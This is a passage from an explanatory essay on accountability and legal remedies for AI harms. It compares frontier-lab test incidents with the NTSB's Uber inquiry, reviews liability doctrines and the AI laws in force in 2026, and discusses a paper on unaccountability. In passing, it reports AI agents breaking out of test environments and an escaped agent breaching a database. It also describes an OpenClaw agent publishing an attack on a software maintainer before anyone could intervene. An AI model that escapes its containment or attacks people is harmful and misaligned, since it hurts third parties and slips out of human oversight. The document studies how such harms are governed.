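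The Commission may not have authority to act. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and the companies were testing models, not selling access to them. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting round the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

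Uber benefited from a similar gap. Arizona asked developers for a written statement if their test cars had nobody inside, but not if an operator was on board. In both cases the rules were lightest while the product was unfinished and its makers had most reason to expect it to fail. Light rules may make sense for research that stays in a laboratory, but not for a test that can affect the public.

Several questions about the AI incidents remain open:

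- Who had the task of isolating the test environments, Anthropic or Irregular, and did anyone check them before the tests began?
- Did a launch date or a budget lead anyone to skip a precaution?
- Do the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have a common cause?
- How many similar incidents has nobody found? Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one. Its later search covered 481 million and found no others as serious, but other companies' searches may have been less thorough.

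Until someone answers the first two questions, nobody can say how much of the blame belongs to Anthropic, its partner or particular managers. The answers would also show whether the race contributed to these incidents or was only the background to them.

### What an outside investigator adds

A company's report on itself can be honest and useful. Anthropic could rerun its model and watch what it did when the evidence changed. The NTSB had no way to do this with the operator in the Uber case, so it could hardly have produced some of what Anthropic's assessment contains. Anthropic also published the record of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could analyse it, and corrected its earlier account within two months.

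A company that reports on its own incident decides what the report covers. Anthropic chose to concentrate on the model. In the Uber case, the NTSB began with the car and the operator and went on to supervision, staffing, drug testing, Arizona's rules and the federal regulator. It compared Arizona with California and Pennsylvania, which Uber would have had little reason to do in a report on its own crash. It made recommendations to the regulator, the state and an association of state officials as well as to Uber.

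An investigator with access to records can also test what people say. The tablet's data contradicted the operator's account. Uber said its managers spot-checked the recordings at random, but it could not document how often and admitted that they usually checked only after somebody reported a violation. Video from the car made the road look so dark that Herzberg seemed to appear only two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found that visibility was much better than the video suggested. In a police test there, an officer in the car could make out a pedestrian from 637 feet away.

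Anthropic has come closer to this than most companies would. It signed an agreement for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR gets wide access to records and can interview employees, who may share confidential information with it, so it can check Anthropic's claims against the evidence. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR needs. Unlike the NTSB, however, METR needs the company's consent to investigate, and both sides have to agree to any extension.

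The NTSB remains a standing investigator for self-driving cars. In 2026 it was investigating a collision in Santa Monica in which a self-driving car operated by Waymo hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The break-ins of 2026 affected more organisations and did more than minor damage, yet the broadest independent inquiry into Anthropic's incidents depends on a contract with Anthropic.

An independent investigator can still leave relevant questions unasked. The NTSB had 20 months and good access to Uber, but it did not examine the claim about career and market pressure. An inquiry into the AI incidents would need to look for that pressure deliberately. The contract with Irregular should show who had to isolate the test environments. The test schedules, and messages between the testers and the people planning the next release, could show whether anyone was short of time.

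## Choosing remedies that change incentives and hold actors to account

An inquiry can establish who decided what, but it does not compensate anyone or stop the next company from doing the same. Compensation and prevention require a court, regulator or legislature to impose a duty on someone. One rule can both punish a company and change its market, though critics and defenders of structural accounts sometimes argue as if they had to choose between the two.

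Suppose three developers each gain $60 million in early sales by skipping a safety test. If a regulator catches half of all violations and fines each offender it catches $10 million, skipping the test costs a developer only $5 million on average, so all three keep doing it. If the fine is above $120 million, skipping loses money on average. A rule backed by a fine that large makes developers accountable because it specifies who must run the test. It also eases the competitive pressure to skip the test, because a developer that runs it no longer expects its rivals to launch without one.

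Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish remedies that stop a harm, correct it, compensate for it or prevent it. Liability mainly compensates, and prevents harm only to the extent that companies expect to pay. Regulation mainly aims to prevent harm, but Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, points out that such regulation rarely makes injured people whole, and that the versions legislators use for AI lack the feedback of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs.

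| Tool | Who answers, and to whom | For what | Effect on rivals' incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Any party at fault, to the injured person | The whole loss, whatever that party's share of the fault | Companies have a reason to check their partners |
| Strict liability | The maker, to the injured person | Harm from a defective product, even if the maker took care | Matching a rival's low standards is no defence |
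| Market-share liability | Makers of the same product, to the injured person | A share of the loss equal to each maker's share of sales | Makers cannot escape because their products look alike |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, to its insurer | The expected cost of its accidents | Careful firms pay less, if insurers can measure the risk |
| Compensation fund | Firms that pay a levy, to a public body | Harms that nobody can trace | Little, unless the levy rises with the risk |
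| Disclosure and audits | The developer, to a regulator and the public | Accurate plans and reports | Depends on who can act on them |
| Approval before release | The developer, to a regulator | Evidence that a model is safe enough | No rival gains by launching an untested model |

### When one wrongdoer cannot pay

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, who ran the mock-jury experiment on blaming AI, give an example of joint and several liability. A victim who is 1% at fault loses $100,000. One defendant is 98% at fault but has little money, and the other is rich but only 1% at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant, who may then try to recover most of that from the other defendant. If each defendant owed only its own share, the rich one would pay $1,000.

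When the main wrongdoer cannot pay, somebody else has to bear the loss. Making the rich defendant pay seems harsh, but otherwise nearly all of the loss stays with a victim who was no more at fault than the defendant.

Joint and several liability suits AI harms to which a developer, a business that deploys the product and a user all contributed. In the experiment, 97 judgments blamed the AI. When the researchers excluded the AI, some of that blame moved to the user alone in 31 of these judgments, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. Users usually have less money than companies, so the rule would protect a victim when blame moves to the user and a company is also at fault. It would not help in the 23 judgments where blame moved only to the victim, because a victim's own share of the blame reduces the compensation owed.

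Courts could protect those victims too if they treated an AI system like an employee. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the 64% total passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. A company that deploys an AI agent would likewise take on the agent's share of the fault.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. They cite Nevada and Oregon, which generally limit careless defendants' liability to their own share of the damages but make exceptions for toxic pollution.

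Jurors might find a rich company slightly at fault just to make it pay. After participants learned of a rule that made a legal threshold matter, only 10 of 258 judgments crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. However, nobody told the participants which party could pay, so the result is weak evidence about jurors who know a company is rich.

The rule gives a developer a reason to care whom it supplies, and its rivals face the same exposure. The developer may check its customers' precautions, require them to carry insurance or charge careless ones more. It may also refuse to supply small firms that could not pay their share, which would further concentrate the market.

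### Liability without proof of carelessness

In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and the industry's usual practice is evidence of what is reasonable. A race can therefore lower the standard by which courts judge every company in it. A court can reject a whole industry's practice, but the injured party has to persuade it that the practice is unreasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held a tugboat owner liable for not supplying radio receivers, even though most tug companies did not supply them either.

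Under strict liability, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. An EU directive applies this rule to AI products released from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, which gives companies less reason to keep evidence secret. No US jurisdiction has enacted a strict liability rule for AI products, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues.

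Suppose an eight-week test would cost a developer $30 million in lost sales and cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 10% to 4%. Under strict liability, the test would save the developer $60 million in damages on average, so it is worth running even if no rival does the same. But a developer with only $200 million can lose no more than that, so the test would save it only $12 million on average, and it would do better financially to skip the test and risk bankruptcy.

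In the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that causes the disaster loses no more than the others. Strict liability makes the company that causes an accident lose more than the others if it can pay for the damage. It has much less effect when the accident costs far more than the company is worth, and none when no court could collect after the disaster.

Insurance can somewhat extend the reach of liability. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) favours strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, with the total capped by law and claims allowed only against the developer. If the law also required insurance up to the cap, an insurer would have to judge the danger before a launch and could charge a careless developer more than a careful one.

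Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but not catastrophes. Insurers also have little record of catastrophic AI accidents to base prices on. Losses above the cap would fall on the victims or the state, so a low cap would recreate the problem of the developer with only $200 million.

### When nobody can tell whose product did it

Between 1941 and 1971, American companies sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, at least 10 or 12 years later. Judith Sindell developed a tumour but could not find out which of about 200 manufacturers had made the drug her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed her case to go ahead by four votes to three.

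The court began with *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a man and nobody could tell whose shot had hit him. Each hunter was liable for the whole injury unless he could prove he had not caused it. Sindell's case was harder, because only five manufacturers were before the court and the one responsible might not be among them.

The majority therefore based liability on sales. A claimant must sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the drug. Each maker then pays a part of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proves it could not have made the drug that injured the claimant. One company had already left Sindell's case by showing that it did not make DES until after she was born.

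Suppose three companies with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market have caused $100 million of damage. Under market-share liability, each company owes only its own share, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), so they owe $50 million, $30 million and $20 million. If the smallest has gone bankrupt, the victims receive $80 million. Under joint and several liability, the victims could collect the whole $100 million from either of the other two.

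The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay even though it had very probably not caused the claimant's injury. The majority answered that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm its own pills had done, but this answer works only across many claimants and not in an individual case.

Market-share liability fits AI products that are nearly identical and leave no trace of their origin. For example, fraudsters might imitate a relative's voice with one of three apps built on the same free model, and the recording might not show which one they used. A court could divide the losses among the app makers according to each app's share of use, although shares are hard to measure when people can copy software for free.

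Dividing liability by market share weakens the incentive to make products safer when some are safer than others. Suppose an industry's products cause $100 million of damage, and a company with 20% of the market prevents $20 million of it by making its own product harmless. Unless the company can prove that its product could not have caused the remaining injuries, it still owes 20% of the remaining $80 million, or $16 million. Its liability falls by only $4 million. Where a developer's logs can show which model acted, requiring the developer to keep and disclose them is a better remedy than dividing the loss by sales.

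The *Sindell* opinion also limits what victims can claim from companies that merely race against the one that caused the harm. Sindell argued that the manufacturers had acted together because they relied on one another's tests and marketing. The court replied that imitating competitors is common in industry, and that her theory would make almost any manufacturer liable for the defects of all the others. On that reasoning, Acme's customers could not sue two rivals simply because those rivals had shortened their own tests in the same spring.

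The court distinguished *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), which concerned children injured by blasting caps that carried no warning. Six companies made nearly all American blasting caps and had left some safety work to their trade association, so a federal court accepted that they might have controlled the risk jointly. The federal court warned that the same approach could be unfair to an industry of countless small producers.

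The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, which makes the industry similar in size to the blasting-cap industry in *Hall*. Victims could try the argument from that case if the labs agreed on a weak testing standard. But if each lab weakened its own tests for fear of falling behind the others, victims would probably fail, and only a regulator could deal with all five.

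### Harms too diffuse for a lawsuit

Some people harmed by AI cannot prove a case against anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with AI. One reason is the problem of many hands: when many actors contribute to a harm, it is hard to establish who is responsible. Another is that companies do not publish full information about how they manage risks, which makes it harder to trace a harm to a particular design choice.

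*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from two American schemes. Under the Superfund law on polluted land, each contributor is liable for its share of the cleanup and must prove any claim that it owes less. At the vaccine injury fund, about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government does not decide whether the vaccine caused the injury.

A fund of that kind could help people whose injuries probably came from AI but who cannot say which system was responsible. It would not hold companies to account, though, because they would pay into it without having to explain their conduct. Under a flat levy, careful and careless developers would also pay the same amount. A levy that rose with a developer's record of incidents would give developers a reason to be careful, but also a reason to hide incidents, so it would need audits.

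Courts can sometimes order a company to change its conduct without tracing a particular injury to it. In 2021 a Dutch court told Shell to cut its carbon emissions sharply, although Shell is not the only cause of climate change and cannot stop it alone. Bziuk (2025) argues in *Can business corporations be legally responsible for structural injustice* that Young's social connection model explains the ruling, and that courts could use the model to turn shared political responsibilities into legal ones.

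In 2024 an appeal court overturned the order against Shell. It accepted that the company had a duty to reduce its emissions but found no basis for setting a specific percentage. A judge asked to slow down one AI developer would face the same difficulty, so legislators would need to set a testing period or limit for courts to enforce.

### The law in December 2026

Existing frontier AI laws rely mainly on disclosure. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for the American laws, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) for the Illinois audits, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) for the EU rules.

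| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main duties or powers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, registration open | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
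| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in yearly sales, the maximum EU fine would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. A company that could make tens of millions of dollars by breaking a rule could treat New York's fine as a cost of doing business, although it might still fear the publicity.

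The state laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that they count only deaths, serious injuries or property damage from a "single incident". Small harms that add up to a large one fall outside the definition, however many developers contributed. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, left out the single-incident condition.

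Liability is largely missing from these state laws by political choice. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A Carnegie Endowment article from July 2025 explains that SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill focused on transparency partly in response to the dispute over SB 1047, and dropped controversial provisions such as developer liability. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

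Several members of Congress now want to go further. None of their three main proposals was law on 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026):

- The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and transparency reports, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported in July. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.
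- The MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The SAFE AI Act would introduce civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could adopt stronger rules.

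The liability provision matters most for people who never chose to use the product. A company whose database is breached by an escaped AI agent has no contract with the developer, and without the provision would have to fit its claim into older law. The provision covers unintended actions, so a developer could not avoid liability because nobody meant the agent to do it. It would also apply to every developer, so none could gain by leaving outsiders to bear such losses. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that a separate draft with a similar aim, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue.

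Other bills divide responsibility between developers and the businesses that deploy their systems. The AI LEAD Act would expose developers to strict liability and let a deployer ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The Senate bill described in Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* would make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm. Joint and several liability gives deployers more reason to be careful, because they cannot count on the developer to pay.

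### Documents or accountability

A published safety framework is an explanation, which is only one part of accountability in Bovens's sense. Disclosure duties can even encourage vagueness. If a law holds a company to whatever it publishes, the company takes on less legal risk by promising to "test appropriately" than by promising to "test for eight weeks", and less still if it adds a clause letting it relax its safeguards when a rival does. Legislators could prevent this by requiring frameworks to state how long tests last, who may shorten them, and how soon the company must tell the regulator if someone does. Each shortened test would then leave a dated record of who shortened it, which an investigator would need to check a company's claim that competition forced the decision.

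Whistleblower protections help because employees can report that a company's framework is false. Audits help because an outsider compares the framework with what the company did, although Illinois will not require audits until 2028. The EU's powers come closest to full accountability, since the Commission can examine a model directly, demand answers and impose a large fine.

These remedies all require staff. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a proposed federal check on new models would bind only as far as the capacity of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, allows. It also argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, would attach consequences to breaching the other duties. But the blueprint it discusses includes this liability only as a single principle, which legislators would still have to turn into a workable standard.

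Some proposals would give companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for openness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes this immunity as a "carrot" for companies that accept audits and disclose their practices. Companies might reveal more if victims' lawyers could not use their disclosures against them, but an immune company would also have little to fear from what it disclosed.

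US law bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports in lawsuits for damages, but Elaine Herzberg's family could still bring a claim against Uber over her death. An AI law could similarly keep a company's incident report out of court while leaving the company liable for the incident.

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to know whether disclosure has changed how developers test. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in implementing the law to matter well beyond the state. One useful sign would be a regulator using a published framework to stop or penalise something a company was doing.

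### When "no one" can answer

All of these remedies assume that someone can be held to account. In *No One to Blame* (August 2026), Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues argue that this is sometimes impossible, however hard people try.

Their search of one academic database returned 472 results. After screening these and following citations, they kept 15 papers and sorted 315 passages from them by the obstacle to accountability that each described. They then did the same with 248 passages from 27 interviews with AI professionals, whom they had originally interviewed for a broader project. Thirteen of the interviewees were technical specialists, seven were legal and seven worked on AI's social effects. The result was 20 conditions, which they turned into 20 diagnostic questions. For example:

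- Is there a specific person in the organisation who is accountable for adverse outcomes?
- Can human oversight keep up with the system's speed, scale or complexity?
- Does the person formally responsible have the authority to intervene?

They applied the questions to OpenClaw, the open-source system behind the agent that attacked a software maintainer, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. Hundreds of people had contributed to the code, and nobody was accountable for the outcome. The agent published its attack before any human could have intervened, and the project had no central way to switch agents off. The three they did not find were excessive deference to the AI, claims that the system was too complex to govern, and the pursuit of profit at the expense of accountability.

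The number 17 needs careful interpretation because, by the paper's own reasoning, some questions would count against every AI system, such as whether it can understand or learn from consequences. The assessment also used three public sources and examined an extreme case, OpenClaw, which the paper calls the most autonomous publicly documented agent.

A critic would point out that people chose this arrangement and could have chosen differently. The project's developers released OpenClaw under a licence that disclaims all liability, and they supplied a default agent template containing the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The operator deployed an agent without being identifiable. OpenAI sponsored the project and supplied reasoning capability but, according to the paper, bears no accountability for what agents do with it.

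The operator fairly clearly benefited from an agent that could act in public without exposing its owner, and a model supplier can gain business from agents whose mistakes it does not pay for. The licence may limit what OpenClaw's users can claim, but the maintainer never agreed to it. The paper records that nobody invoked or considered a legal remedy, though one may still have been possible.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues largely accept this objection. They cite research showing that some organisations exploit the absence of accountability as a strategic resource, and describe unaccountability as "maintained rather than merely encountered". Their claim that effort is useless applies only while the arrangement stays the same. Some conditions disappear once an organisation names a responsible person, but most require new rules, liability regimes or incentives to remove, and actors who benefit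 from the current ones tend to resist such changes.

The only condition the paper treats as permanent is that an AI system cannot itself be accountable, because it cannot experience punishment or remorse. Even this claim, the paper's most pessimistic, does not excuse the people involved, because the paper responds to it by proposing strict liability, which makes people liable regardless of fault, or restrictions on the use of such systems.

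The 20 questions are therefore most useful before a launch. For each question answered "no", a regulator can identify who could change the answer to "yes" and make that change a condition of use. A hosting platform could require every agent to have a registered operator, and an operator could require human approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person.

Twenty passages in the interviews described practitioners who had no contact with the standards that applied to them, a problem that none of the 15 papers mentioned. New legislation will not change practitioners' incentives if they don't know it exists.

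### A form for writing up a harm

A short form can connect an explanation of a harm to its remedies. Here it is for Acme, the invented developer, after its product has injured customers:

| Entry | What to write | Acme |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What someone did or failed to do, and when | In March, Acme cut its safety test from eight weeks to two |
| Decider | The person or body with the authority | The chief executive |
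| Alternatives | Each realistic option and its cost | Sell to 200 customers while the full test continued, and lose six weeks of wider sales |
| Pressure | The incentive, and the evidence for it | The chief executive said a rival was about to launch, and two other developers shortened their tests that spring |
| Who can change the pressure | Those who set the rules or support the market | The legislature, which had set no minimum test, and the three developers, which could ask for one |
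| Duty each now has | A task, a deadline and a body that will check | Acme compensates the injured and completes the full test before selling again, with the regulator's approval. Its rivals report their test results to the regulator by 1 July. The legislature votes on an eight-week minimum this session, in a recorded vote |

It helps to fill in the decision, the decider and the alternatives before the pressure, so that the writer doesn't put "the race" in place of a decision. Writers should state in each entry what they don't know, as they would have to in the decider and pressure entries for Anthropic's test incidents.

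The last entry is the hardest to complete because some duties have no body to check whether they are met. In those cases, the legislature's duty includes creating such a body or giving an existing regulator the power to act.
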